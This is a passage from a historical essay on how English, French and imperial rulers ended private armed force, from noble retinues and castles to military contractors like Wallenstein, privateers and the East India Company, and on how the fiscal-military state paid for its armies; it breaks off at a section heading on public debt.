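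The fine far exceeded the capital value of all Bergavenny's English estates, so he could not have paid it. Henry VII negotiated, and in the meantime barred him from entering Kent, Surrey, Sussex or Hampshire without permission. A royal account book lists payments due from him in February 1508. Henry VII died in April 1509 and Henry VIII cancelled what remained, so Bergavenny can have paid only a small part. The new king pardoned him, put him back on the royal council and took him to war in France in 1513. In 1516 Bergavenny faced another indictment, this time for retaining 85 men.

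McKelvie argues that Henry VII never expected to collect such fines in full and used them to keep nobles in debt. James Stanley, Bishop of Ely, owed even more, £145,610. Other men signed bonds promising to pay the king a large sum if they misbehaved. Sir Piers Edgecombe, for example, was bound with the Earl of Devon in 1,000 marks (about £667) not to retain anyone illegally. Controlling nobles through debts and bonds was cheaper than besieging castles and left the Crown's future commanders alive. But it depended on the king being willing to call in the debts, and it weakened under his son, Henry VIII, who was not. It is also unclear how much Bergavenny's punishment frightened other lords. The historian James Ross notes that no chronicle or letter of the time mentions it, and asks whether contemporaries cared about it as much as modern historians do.

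### Licensed retinues and the northern border

The 1504 act exempted anyone with the king's written permission. Sir Thomas Lovell, a close adviser of Henry VII, used such a licence to retain 1,365 men, nearly three times as many as Bergavenny had. Henry evidently cared less about the size of a private following than about whether he trusted its leader. In 1487 he had already made it illegal for other lords to retain the officers and tenants of the Crown's estates.

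The later Tudors kept fuller records. Between 1541 and 1585 the patent rolls, the Crown's register of its open letters, contain 138 licences to retain, none for more than 200 men. On one day in April 1550, the government of the young Edward VI issued them to 31 people. The king calculated in his journal that these licences covered 2,340 men. Popular risings had shaken the country the previous summer, and his ministers wanted trusted men who could quickly use their private followings to protect the state against another rising.

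Defending the border with Scotland always required armed lords. The 1468 act therefore let the wardens of the border give livery north of the River Trent whenever they had to raise men to defend it. Henry VII made a similar exception in Ireland. McKelvie reports that when Henry extended the retaining laws there in 1494–1495, he allowed lords to keep retinues if they declared who was in them and answered for their conduct.

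Licensing was risky because a noble who was loyal to one ruler might rebel against the next. In March 1558 Mary I allowed Thomas Percy, Earl of Northumberland, whose family had long guarded the border, to retain 200 men. In November 1569 he and the Earl of Westmorland led the Northern Rising against Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth I. They occupied Durham and restored the Catholic mass in its cathedral. The licence probably made little difference to the rising, since an earl could call out tenants and neighbours without one. Elizabeth's government raised a much larger army, mostly from counties further south, and the earls fled to Scotland before it reached them. Leonard Dacre, of the other great border family, fought on in the north-west until a royal force defeated him in February 1570. The Crown hanged hundreds of ordinary rebels. The Scots later handed Northumberland over, and he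 was beheaded at York in 1572.

Elizabeth could defeat the earls because she had soldiers who did not come from northern retinues. The Crown had been building up such forces for a century. According to *The English Military Clientele 1542-1618*, between 1470 and 1542 kings used the income from their own estates to create a royal affinity, a larger version of a great lord's network of followers, and drew their central forces from it. The militia, which had roots in a statute of 1285, supplied more men. In principle it included every able-bodied man from sixteen to sixty. From the middle of the sixteenth century, the Crown increasingly put each county's militia under a lord lieutenant, and after war with Spain began in 1585 it appointed lieutenants across most of the country. They were usually noblemen, so a peer could still lead the men of his county to war, but he now did so under a royal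 commission that the queen could withdraw.

### Did the Tudors win a monopoly of violence?

In *The Crisis of the Aristocracy* (1965), the historian Lawrence Stone wrote, in a passage Tilly quotes, that the Tudors' greatest triumph was "the ultimately successful assertion of a royal monopoly of violence both public and private". Tilly lists four campaigns behind this success: the Tudors broke up the lords' great retinues, razed their fortresses, curbed their habit of settling disputes by violence, and discouraged their tenants and dependants from helping them. But Stone thought the monopoly became effective in the biggest cities and smallest villages only in the nineteenth century, with the growth of police forces.

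Later historians have found that the Crown relied on noble retinues for much longer than this picture might suggest. Norton reports that Steven Gunn dates the change to the 1540s, when forces raised by royal commissioners in the counties replaced retinues. That was about forty years after the celebrated act of 1504. A review in Reading Religion of Gunn's *The English People at War in the Age of Henry VIII* describes a shift from "quasi-feudal" recruitment to something like national conscription. In the French war of 1513, Sir Thomas Blount and his son each captained 98 men in the Earl of Shrewsbury's retinue. Sir Thomas had supplied twelve of his 98 himself, after the king wrote to ask for them.

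Norton argues that the old ties lasted longer still. Local gentry helped run the militia, and men often served under captains they already knew. She finds that personal loyalty drove military service even late in Elizabeth's reign. She acknowledges that her evidence comes from a single family, but the family's pride in military service was common enough among the gentry, many of whom had themselves shown in armour on their tombs.

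The licences suggest how to reconcile these views. The patent rolls record 67 for Edward VI's reign, or about ten a year, and 40 for Mary's five years, but only 25 for the first twenty-seven years of Elizabeth's reign, fewer than one a year. The decline may partly reflect lords no longer asking for licences, but it fits Stone's "ultimately". His account is right about the outcome, but it misleads readers about the means if they take it to describe a war on the nobility. The Crown punished some retinues and hired others until the counties could supply soldiers, and then let retaining fade.

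### Castles, duels and La Rochelle

McKelvie found no French laws on livery like the English ones, although the ordinance of 1439 had forbidden private companies of soldiers. The greater problem for French kings by 1600 was fortification. Civil wars between Catholics and Protestants had filled the country with defended towns and castles, many of them held by nobles who had fought the Crown. Henry IV, the first Bourbon king, ended those wars in 1598 with the Edict of Nantes. He let the Huguenots, as French Protestants were called, keep garrisons in a number of towns for a limited period and paid towards them, thereby licensing private forces on a scale that no Tudor would have allowed.

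Tilly dates the great disarmament of France to the 1620s, when Cardinal Richelieu became chief minister to Henry's son, Louis XIII. In July 1626 the king ordered the demolition of town and castle fortifications in the interior of the kingdom, but spared those that guarded the frontiers. According to the order, his subjects would no longer have to fear these strongholds, and he would no longer have to pay for garrisons in them. Those fears were justified, because villages suffered when they had to feed a rebel's troops sheltering in a castle. Demolition was slow and expensive, and how much of a castle came down depended on who owned it and how far the Crown trusted him.

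Richelieu also attacked the nobles' claim that they could settle quarrels with their own swords. Earlier edicts had threatened duellists with penalties so harsh that they went largely unenforced. An edict of February 1626 replaced them with milder, graduated ones, keeping death for the gravest cases, and this time the king meant to apply them. The Count of Bouteville, a member of the powerful Montmorency family, had fought more than twenty duels and fled abroad after one of them. He came back in May 1627 and fought another in the middle of Paris, in daylight. The king refused every plea for mercy and had him beheaded in June. Bouteville had challenged the state's monopoly on what Weber called "legitimate" force, though he posed no threat to the royal army, because a duellist treats his own honour as sufficient authority to kill. The execution showed that rank would not protect a duellist,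 but nobles went on duelling, and Louis XIV was still issuing edicts against it half a century later.

The port of La Rochelle, the strongest Huguenot town, was a real military rival. It had its own walls and ships, and England could send it help by sea. The royal army surrounded it in 1627 and built a barrier of stone and sunken ships across the harbour. Two English fleets failed to relieve the town in 1628. It surrendered that October, after hunger had killed most of its people, and the king had its landward walls pulled down. By the Peace of Alès in June 1629, the remaining Huguenots gave up their fortresses and political assemblies, while Louis confirmed their freedom of worship and their civil rights.

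Under the Peace of Alès, the king forced the Huguenots to give up their arms and fortifications but promised that they could keep their religion. The promise made surrender much easier to accept for people who had expected to lose their religion too. The settlement kept peace between the Huguenots and the Crown for decades. But the Huguenots no longer had any means of holding the Crown to its promise, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes and outlawed their worship.

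### The Fronde and the royal army

According to Tilly, Richelieu was declaring the royal monopoly of force as doctrine by the later 1620s, but it took another half-century to become effective. The Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, showed that the Crown did not yet have that monopoly. It began when Louis XIV was still a boy, as a dispute over taxes and offices between the Crown and the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's leading law court. Great nobles then joined with armies of their own.

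The most dangerous was the Prince of Condé, the Crown's best general. In early 1649 he blockaded Paris on the government's behalf. A year later the government, alarmed by his demands, arrested him. After his release he raised troops against it and allied with Spain, then at war with France. In July 1652, at the edge of Paris, he fought a royal army led by the Viscount of Turenne, who had himself been a rebel two years before.

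Richelieu's demolitions had not prevented any of this. They had deprived rebels of places to hold out in the interior, but a prince could still raise an army if he had regiments whose officers owed him their posts, a province to govern, and money or a foreign ally. Razing castles, like banning badges in Tudor England, removed the most visible part of a lord's power.

Two successive war ministers, Michel Le Tellier and his son, the Marquis of Louvois, reduced noble commanders' control over the French army. Le Tellier took charge of the war office in 1643, and Louvois ran it until his death in 1691. They placed inspectors over the regiments and improved the supply of food and pay, so that soldiers had less reason to depend on a commander's own money. In 1661 Louis XIV abolished the post of colonel general of the infantry, whose noble holder had controlled the appointment of infantry officers,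 and took over those appointments himself. By the late 1670s he had an army of about a quarter of a million men, far more than any French prince could raise.

The Crown absorbed the nobles' troops, but the nobles stayed in the army. They still bought regiments and companies and often spent their own money on them, so a young nobleman who wanted to command soldiers had a better chance than ever, as long as he served the king. Condé fought for Spain until the peace of 1659, received a pardon, and later led French armies again.

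The French crown also made obedience profitable. William Beik, in *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985), followed the taxes of Languedoc, a large southern province, and found that a substantial share went to the province's own nobles and officials instead of the king. They received it as salaries, pensions, fees for collection and interest on loans. Louis XIV protected these incomes and the social rank that came with them, and the local elite helped him collect more from everyone else. Beik's nobles look more like the king's partners than a defeated class, in an arrangement funded by ordinary taxpayers.

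Languedoc may not have been typical. It had kept a provincial assembly that bargained over taxes, which many French provinces lacked, and this put its elite in an unusually good position to claim a share. Beik's finding also leaves a role for force. La Rochelle and the defeat of the Fronde had made rebellion look unlikely to succeed, and a pension was more attractive to a noble who had lost hope of getting his way with an army. Premise 2 holds for France if "disarming" includes these payments. If it means only suppression, the premise leaves out much of what kept the nobility from rebelling.

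### Conditions that England and France shared

Premise 5 depends on why disarming worked, and four conditions were present in both kingdoms. The first is that officials could see most of the arms. Castles were hard to hide, and a lord who dressed his followers in his colours showed how many he had. Enforcement became harder as the law moved from badges to private promises, so the English statutes of 1468 and 1504 relied heavily on informers and questioning under oath. Even badges could mislead, because some men wore the livery of lords who had dismissed them or never employed them.

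The kings could also reach their rivals. Bergavenny's estates lay in counties where the king's judges sat, so Henry VII could threaten his whole fortune without sending soldiers. Royal control was weaker at a distance and across frontiers. The English Crown licensed armed retinues on the Scottish border and in Ireland that it would have punished in Kent, and Louis XIV could not reach Condé while Spain employed him.

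Kings also offered the people they disarmed something in return. An English peer could become a lord lieutenant, a French one could have a royal regiment and a pension, and the Huguenots got toleration. The Crown was better off making these offers than fighting continual civil wars, and they gave the disarmed a reason to prefer the new order. But the offers depended on rulers keeping their word, and Louis XIV revoked the Huguenots' toleration in 1685.

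Finally, disarming the nobility took generations. In England, 117 years passed between Edward IV's statute and the widespread appointment of lords lieutenant in 1585. Men who had grown up with retinues had to die and leave heirs who expected to serve at court or in a royal army. In France, nearly ninety years passed between the order of 1626 and the death of Louis XIV in 1715. The crown then went to a small child again, and for the first time in such a regency, no great lord raised an army.

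## Ending licensed private force: contractors, privateers and chartered companies

The nobles whom kings disarmed had mostly inherited their castles and followers. Rulers also used licensed private force, meaning violence by private parties with a state's permission, and some of these parties became stronger than any duke. Military contractors raised and led regiments, privateers hunted enemy merchant ships, and chartered companies kept armies overseas.

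Contractors, privateers and chartered companies have a government's permission to use force, which rebels and pirates lack. Losey (2026) explains in *Could There Be "Modern Pirates" In The U.S?* that under American law, a private citizen who seizes a ship commits piracy, but the same citizen may lawfully capture enemy property with a letter of marque, the government commission that privateers carried.

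A licence gives privateers little protection from a government that does not recognise the one that issued it. Abraham Lincoln regarded the Confederacy as a rebellion, and when it commissioned privateers in 1861, he announced that he would treat their crews as pirates. A New York jury could not agree on a verdict against the crew of the *Savannah*, but a court in Philadelphia convicted men from the *Jefferson Davis*. The Confederacy threatened to hang captured Union officers in return, and Lincoln's government began treating privateers as prisoners of war.

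### How a colonel raised a regiment

In *The Business of War*, Parrott describes private contractors who, besides supplying soldiers, fed and clothed armies, made weapons, built warships and fortresses, and took on whole naval operations. He places the height of this system between about 1560 and 1660.

To raise a regiment, a ruler gave a colonel a commission and a contract that set the number of men, their pay, and when and where they had to assemble. The colonel chose his captains, who often invested money of their own. They paid each recruit a bounty and bought weapons, often on credit. At the assembly, the ruler's officials counted the men, and from then on the ruler owed their wages. He usually paid late, so the colonel borrowed to keep the regiment together. The colonel recovered his money by deducting the cost of equipment from the men's pay, drawing wages for soldiers who had died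 or deserted, and taking plunder. Parrott notes that contractors recovered their costs by force if necessary, even in their employer's territory.

A regiment was therefore an investment. Suppose a colonel spends 20,000 thalers raising 1,000 men, and the ruler owes the regiment 8,000 a month but pays only half. If the colonel covers the shortfall, then after a year the ruler owes him:

20,000 + (12 × 4,000) = 68,000 thalers.

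The figures are invented, but they show why the ruler and the colonel had reason to stay together. The ruler could not easily dismiss a colonel to whom he owed so much, and the colonel would probably lose the money if he changed sides.

Rulers accepted these terms because the alternative was to pay for an army in peacetime. In a 2012 Cambridge University Press interview, *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'*, Parrott says contractors flourish when states cannot or will not invest heavily in permanent military facilities such as dockyards and cannon foundries.

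### Wallenstein

In 1625 the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, needed an army to fight Denmark. He had been relying on troops from the Catholic League, an alliance of German princes led by Bavaria. Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who had grown rich on estates confiscated from rebels, offered to raise an army on his own credit. His banker, Hans de Witte, borrowed from merchants across Europe against future "contributions", the regular payments that Wallenstein demanded from the towns and districts his troops occupied, including friendly ones. By the end of the decade Wallenstein had more than 100,000 men on paper. Ferdinand could not repay Wallenstein in cash, so he gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg, whose dukes had sided with Denmark.

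The German princes hated paying for this army and feared that Emperor Ferdinand would use it against them. In the summer of 1630 they made him dismiss Wallenstein, and de Witte, whose loans depended on the contributions, killed himself soon afterwards. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed in northern Germany that summer. After Gustavus routed the League's army in 1631, Ferdinand had to ask Wallenstein to come back.

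Wallenstein raised a second army and fought the Swedes at Lützen in November 1632, where Gustavus Adolphus died. During the next year he negotiated secretly with Emperor Ferdinand's enemies. Historians still disagree about whether he was seeking a general peace or a crown. In January 1634 he had nearly fifty senior officers sign a promise of loyalty to him. Ferdinand decided to remove him but did not dare to announce it for more than three weeks. When he did, most of the army deserted Wallenstein within days. Wallenstein fled to the border town of Eger, where Irish and Scottish officers killed him on 25 February. Ferdinand divided Wallenstein's estates among the commanders who had stayed loyal to the emperor.

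Emperor Ferdinand defeated Wallenstein without a second army because Wallenstein's colonels depended more on the emperor. Wallenstein could promise to repay them, but only Ferdinand had a lawful claim to the taxes and confiscated land that would cover the debt. Ferdinand also had the authority to declare Wallenstein a traitor. Even so, he came close to losing because he had licensed a force he could not pay.

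The Peace of Prague, which Ferdinand concluded with Saxony in May 1635, was partly an attempt to stop this from happening again. It dissolved the princes' alliances and combined the Empire's troops into one army that served in Ferdinand's name. But Saxony and Bavaria kept command of their own contingents, and France entered the war. In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia confirmed that the princes could make alliances, except against the emperor or the Empire. The larger princes therefore gained the monopoly on force in their own lands. Brandenburg-Prussia, which had suffered badly in the war, had a permanent army of 80,000 by 1740, although Parrott notes that it needed foreign recruits to reach that size.

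### Did contractors delay the state or build it?

Parrott argues that private credit and supply networks gave governments a military "reach" they could not otherwise have had. Historians used to treat contractors as a poor substitute for the state armies that eventually replaced them. Parrott thinks they wrongly assumed that any power a private commander gained was power the state lost. In his view, armed forces run entirely by the state are the exception in European history, and governments pursued them seriously only between about 1760 and 1960.

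Younger (2013), reviewing the book, accepts that historians have underrated private enterprise but doubts some of Parrott's conclusions. Parrott argues that the later armies of the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) fought well because each colonel had a stake in the quality of his regiment. Younger thinks experience and discipline explain as much, and notes that these supposedly effective armies fought for three decades without achieving much politically. He also questions whether "private" is a useful word. A captain who took a king's money to recruit a company might count as a mercenary or as a regular officer, and either way the king's power was growing.

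Younger's last point qualifies Parrott's thesis more than it refutes it. If a contractor fought under the ruler's commission, the ruler could hold a monopoly in Weber's sense while owning hardly any of the army. Parrott's evidence is strongest on the claim that contracts gave rulers large armies before they had the officials to run them, and weaker on the claim that contracts helped create those officials. But according to Younger's summary of the book, states took more direct control later in the seventeenth century, and increasingly bought supplies and ships, rather than ready-made regiments, from private firms.

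Most contractors were never rivals of the rulers who hired them, so premise 2, that rulers disarmed their rivals, fits Wallenstein's last weeks well enough but not the usual case. Rulers stopped needing contractors as they became able to pay for their own regiments, so they needed the money before they could establish a monopoly on force.

### Letters of marque and prize courts

According to TRT World's *‘Pirates’ of the Caribbean*, a letter of marque described the ship, specified lawful targets and required a bond that the owner would forfeit for breaking the terms. Under the American law of 1812, the bond was $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150.

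A privateer captain who took a merchant ship put some of his men aboard to sail it to a friendly port. There an admiralty court examined the ship's papers and heard anyone who claimed the vessel or its cargo. If the judge found the capture lawful, he condemned the ship as a prize and ordered its sale. Otherwise he returned it to its owner and could make the captors pay damages. Honest buyers wanted a court's judgment before they paid, so a captain who ignored the rules had trouble selling what he took.

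American law split the proceeds equally between the ship's owners and its crew unless they had agreed otherwise. Suppose a prize brought in $60,000 after duties and costs. Two per cent, or $1,200, went to a pension fund for wounded privateersmen and the families of the dead. That left:

(60,000 − 1,200) ÷ 2 = $29,400 for the owners, and the same for the crew.

If the crew's half was divided into 300 shares, each was worth $98. A seaman with one share earned the equivalent of about eight months' navy pay at $12 a month, and a captain with sixteen shares earned $1,568. Both usually earned nothing if the ship made no captures.

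James Madison's government issued about 500 letters of marque during the War of 1812, when the US Navy had fewer than twenty seagoing warships. The privateers captured roughly 1,300 British merchant vessels, although the British retook many of them before they reached port. Privateering was a cheap way for a country with many merchant ships and few warships to attack a much stronger enemy.

But because privateers fought for profit, they had little reason to attack warships, which carried guns instead of valuable cargo, and good reason to stop neutral merchants on the chance of finding enemy goods. They also competed with the navy for sailors. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* notes that many privateers kept raiding as pirates in peacetime, when their governments expected them to return to ordinary trade.

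### The Declaration of Paris

The agreement that abolished privateering began as a wartime convenience. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, Britain and France agreed in 1854, during the Crimean War, not to seize enemy goods from neutral ships or neutral goods from enemy ships, and the warring powers announced that they would not issue letters of marque. When the war ended, the governments at the peace congress made these arrangements permanent. The *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, signed in Paris on 16 April 1856, contains four rules:

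1. Privateering is abolished.
2. Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe from capture, except contraband such as weapons.
3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe too, with the same exception.
4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to really close the coast.

Under the bargain behind the rules, Britain gave up its old claim to take enemy goods from neutral ships, a claim that had caused repeated quarrels. In return, the other countries that signed would no longer use privateers against its huge merchant fleet. The declaration bound its parties only in their dealings with each other, so a government that joined could still use privateers against one that stayed out. Nearly every state eventually joined.

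The United States did not join the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. Secretary of State William Marcy argued that year that a country with a small navy needed privateers at sea just as it needed volunteers on land, and that the ban would favour the great naval powers. He offered to join if the others would also protect private property from capture by warships, but they did not accept. In 1861, with Confederate privateers at sea, a later Secretary of State, William Seward, offered to join without Marcy's condition. Britain would agree only if joining had no bearing on the civil war already under way, and Seward dropped the idea.

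Neither the Union nor the Confederacy had signed the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. Confederate privateering still declined quickly, partly because Britain and other neutral powers refused to let either side bring captured ships into their ports. The Union navy was also blockading the South, so captains had few places left to sell the ships they took. Foreign governments could therefore make privateering unprofitable even when neither side in a war had agreed to give it up.

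Privateers were also becoming less useful when the declaration was made. According to TRT World, industrial states could build more warships of their own by the nineteenth century. Britain and France therefore gave up less by accepting the ban than they would have a century earlier, so it is weak evidence of whether states would give up a weapon they still badly needed.

### Letters of marque in Congress

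The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque, and some members want to do so again. Tim Burchett introduced a House bill in February 2025 to license private attacks on drug cartels, and Mike Lee followed in the Senate that December. In August 2025 David Schweikert proposed using the letters against online crime. His *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let the president commission private parties to seize anyone the president holds responsible for cybercrime against the United States, as well as their property. Its definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments. The bill requires a bond but doesn't provide a court to judge the seizures, and judgment by a court was the main check on privateers in 1812.

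Neither House bill had left the Foreign Affairs Committee by June 2026, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us's pages *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* and *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. KSL reported in July that Senator Mike Lee's cartel bill had not advanced either. That month he introduced another bill, for hackers. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from his office, describes letters of marque that would require a bond and activity logs and forbid knowing attacks on US citizens. The president could put up to 15% of recovered assets towards bounties. By September, Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, judged that the hacker bill was making no progress. All these bills will lapse unless they pass before the next Congress, which Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says will convene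 on 3 January 2027.

In August 2026 the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered a programme that licenses vetted American companies to break into or disrupt the computer systems of foreign criminal groups. Federal officials must approve each operation in writing and may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million. The two officials in charge of the programme cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

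Hardy points out that the memorandum never mentions letters of marque or prizes and offers companies no obvious financial reward. The memorandum also relies on an untested reading of the law enforcement exception in the federal computer crime statute. In October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and legal protection were still unresolved. The companies would be closer to early modern contractors than to privateers, but under much tighter supervision than Wallenstein accepted.

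### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600, granting a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II's charter of 1661 also let the Company fortify its settlements and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. According to E-IR, the Company's private warships protected British trade in the Indian Ocean from privateers and pirates. The arrangement suited the Crown because investors paid for the ships, forts and soldiers.

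Some writers now liken AI developers to the East India Company, which became a territorial power in the mid-eighteenth century. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, expected an annual surplus of about £1.65 million. With this money the Company could pay for an army far larger than its trade would have supported. By the 1850s it was collecting more than £30 million a year, and in 1857 it had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers in its Bengal, Madras and Bombay armies.

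Clive's forecast was too optimistic. Military costs rose, officials enriched themselves, and shareholders insisted on higher dividends. A famine killed millions in Bengal around 1770. Two years later the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the opportunity to start taking control of the Company, which took 85 years.

| Year | What Parliament changed |
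|---|---|
| 1773 | Limited dividends until the Company repaid its loan; created a governor-general with a council in Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct civil, military and tax policy in India |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants, but left the Company its monopoly of the tea and China trades |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's remaining trade and left it governing India in trust for the Crown, with shareholders' dividends paid from Indian taxes |
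| 1858 | Transferred the Company's territories, government and armed forces to the Crown |

Parliament could do this without fighting because the Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain and depended on the British state. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and it needed government loans, royal regiments and the Royal Navy. But it also had influence in Parliament, because many politicians owned its stock and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the House of Commons. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill that would have put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, after George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy.

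The act of 1784 declared schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but supervision did not stop the Company from conquering most of the Indian subcontinent over the next seventy years. Letters took months to reach India, so governors-general could begin wars before London could forbid them. Ministers rarely gave back the territory afterwards.

### The rising of 1857 and the Company's soldiers

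In May 1857 Indian soldiers at Meerut rose against their British officers and marched on Delhi, where they proclaimed the aged Mughal emperor their leader. They believed the grease on their new rifle cartridges came from cows and pigs, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. They also resented changes to their terms of service and the Company's recent annexation of Awadh, where many Bengal soldiers came from. Most regiments of the Bengal army mutinied or had to give up their arms, while the Madras army and most of the Bombay army stayed obedient. British forces retook Delhi in September with the help of Punjabi and Gurkha troops, and brutally suppressed the rest of the rising over the following year.

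The company's directors in London had lost control of their own employees, though they had not rebelled themselves. A charter addressed to the directors could do little to prevent that loss of control. Parliament responded by absorbing the company's army. Absorption was the last of the four methods that English and French kings had used on their nobles.

The Company's European soldiers, about 15,000 men, objected to being transferred to the queen's service without being asked, and they demanded a new enlistment bounty. After protests in 1859 the government offered them a discharge instead, and about 10,000 accepted. Most of the others joined new regiments of the British army. The Crown kept the Indian troops as a separate army, but it disbanded most of the old Bengal regiments, raised the proportion of British soldiers to roughly one for every two Indians, and put nearly all the artillery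 in British hands. The Company survived as a shell until 1874.

Parliament now had full authority over the army in India. The Indians whose taxes paid for it had no vote in Parliament, so taking the army away from a private company did not make it answerable to them.

### Why states gave up private force

Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), looks for a single explanation of these changes. A review on the blog Posthegemony (2006) describes her question as why states would end a long tradition that had benefited both the strong and the weak. Thomson argues that rulers first used private force abroad to gain wealth and power while denying responsibility for what their agents did. But privateers became pirates, companies fought each other while their governments were at peace, and citizens who enlisted in foreign armies threatened to draw their own countries into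 wars. Other governments demanded redress, and a state that wanted to hold others responsible for their subjects had to accept responsibility for its own. In her view, the monopoly on force therefore came from the shared practices of many rulers, and no government could have created it alone.

American neutrality law fits this account well. In 1793 the French envoy Edmond Genêt commissioned privateers in American ports to attack British ships, and Britain held the United States responsible. The next year, Congress barred people from accepting foreign military commissions or fitting out warships for foreign powers on American territory. Britain adopted similar restrictions in 1819, and other countries followed. The Declaration of Paris fits even better, because it was an explicit agreement among governments that protected only those that joined.

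Thomson's explanation fits the other cases less well. Ferdinand turned on Wallenstein because he feared losing his own throne, and rulers stopped hiring whole regiments mainly when they could afford to raise their own. No foreign government forced Parliament to take over the East India Company's army. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) finds Thomson's argument convincing and summarises it as showing that states had no exclusive claim to legitimate international force until about 1900. But her book is about force used across borders, which is narrower than the monopoly in premise 3, since a state can suppress its privateers and still face armed lords at home.

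Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman give a better account of the companies in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). They use the term "company-states" for bodies such as the East India Company, which combined private shareholders with powers that normally belong to a government. They argue that these companies succeeded in the seventeenth century because they could raise capital and manage agents on the other side of the world when kings did both badly. In their account, the companies declined when wars between European powers became too expensive for them, and when Europeans came to believe that trading and governing belonged to different kinds of institution. The East India Company's bankruptcy crisis in 1772 supports the first explanation, and the 1833 act that made it stop trading if it wanted to go on governing supports the second.

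Neither change was permanent. In the 1880s Britain chartered a new set of companies to govern parts of Africa and Borneo, because it again wanted territory without paying for it. One of them soon caused the kind of incident Thomson describes. At the end of 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, an administrator of the British South Africa Company, led several hundred of its armed police and other volunteers into the Transvaal, an independent republic, hoping to support an uprising that never happened. His men surrendered within days, and the German emperor publicly congratulated the Transvaal's president. The British government put Jameson on trial and took command of the Company's police, but let the Company keep governing Rhodesia until 1923.

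## Taxes, debt and officials

A ruler who took over the regiments of nobles and contractors had to pay the soldiers in peacetime as well as in war. According to the first half of premise 3, the monopoly on force brought regular taxation and administration. The historian John Brewer, in *The Sinews of Power* (1989), used the term "fiscal-military state" for a government whose taxes, debts and offices exist mainly to pay for war. The term fits early modern European budgets. Gennaioli and Voth put military costs at 80% or more of government spending, and in wartime these costs often exceeded a government's entire tax revenue.

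### From royal estates to regular taxes

Medieval kings lived largely on income from their own lands. Tilly notes that until the sixteenth century the English expected their king to manage on this income and to levy taxes only for war. Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, broke with this custom in the tax bills he drafted for 1534 and 1540, which he justified on other grounds as well as war. War still caused most later tax increases.

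Land was a poor source of money for a long war, because a king could raise a large sum from it quickly only by selling it. Elizabeth I sold Crown estates to help pay for her war with Spain, which left her successors with less rent. In 1643, while it was fighting Charles I, Parliament found a better source in the excise, a tax on beer and other goods produced or sold within the country. The tax continued after the war. In 1660 the restored Charles II gave up his feudal rights over landowners in exchange for a permanent share of the excise, which shifted the burden from landowners to beer drinkers.

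These dates fit premise 3 poorly. The English Crown had largely replaced noble retinues with county militias by 1585, but the large increases in English taxes came in the 1640s and after 1689. For about half a century, English monarchs had no serious armed rival at home but were still short of money.

### Tax farmers, sold offices and the excise

Early modern rulers had few officials, so many of them used tax farming, in which financiers paid the ruler a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax for some years and kept whatever they collected beyond that. A group that paid 1 million for a salt tax, spent 100,000 on collectors and took in 1.3 million would make a profit of 200,000. The ruler got a predictable income, often in advance, but didn't learn how much the tax yielded, which put him at a disadvantage when he negotiated the next contract.

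French kings also sold offices. A buyer paid a lump sum to become a judge or a treasurer, and received a salary, fees and often a tax exemption. If the post cost 10,000 livres and paid a salary of 500, the king had in effect borrowed at 5%. From 1604 an office-holder could pay a yearly fee of one-sixtieth of the post's value for the right to leave the post to his heir. The Crown could not remove these officials without buying them out, so it came to supervise the provinces through intendants, commissioners whom it could recall at will.

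England stopped farming its customs in 1671 and its excise in 1683. Brewer describes the excise service that followed as the most impressive part of the British state. It grew from about 1,200 officers in 1690 to about 4,900 in the early 1780s. Recruits had to learn the arithmetic of measuring barrels and vats. Each officer followed a fixed round of brewers and other traders and recorded his measurements in a book, and a supervisor checked some of the measurements without warning. The service moved officers between districts so they would not become too friendly with the people they taxed.

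Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, report that about 90% of gross tax revenue reached the central treasury in eighteenth-century England, compared with an estimated 40% in France before the Revolution. To put 90 million into the treasury, a government therefore had to collect:

90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 million at the English rate, or 90 ÷ 0.4 = 225 million at the French rate.

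Local bodies spent some of the French difference on public purposes, including defence, so not all of it was waste. But the king could not easily send that money to whichever army needed it most.

A state could employ salaried tax collectors without having a parliament. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in the war that began in 1740 and more than doubled the province's tax revenue. According to Gennaioli and Voth, historians generally attribute the increase to Prussia's use of salaried officials instead of tax farmers and its suppression of the Silesian Estates, the region's representative assembly.

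### Public debt and the ratchet effect

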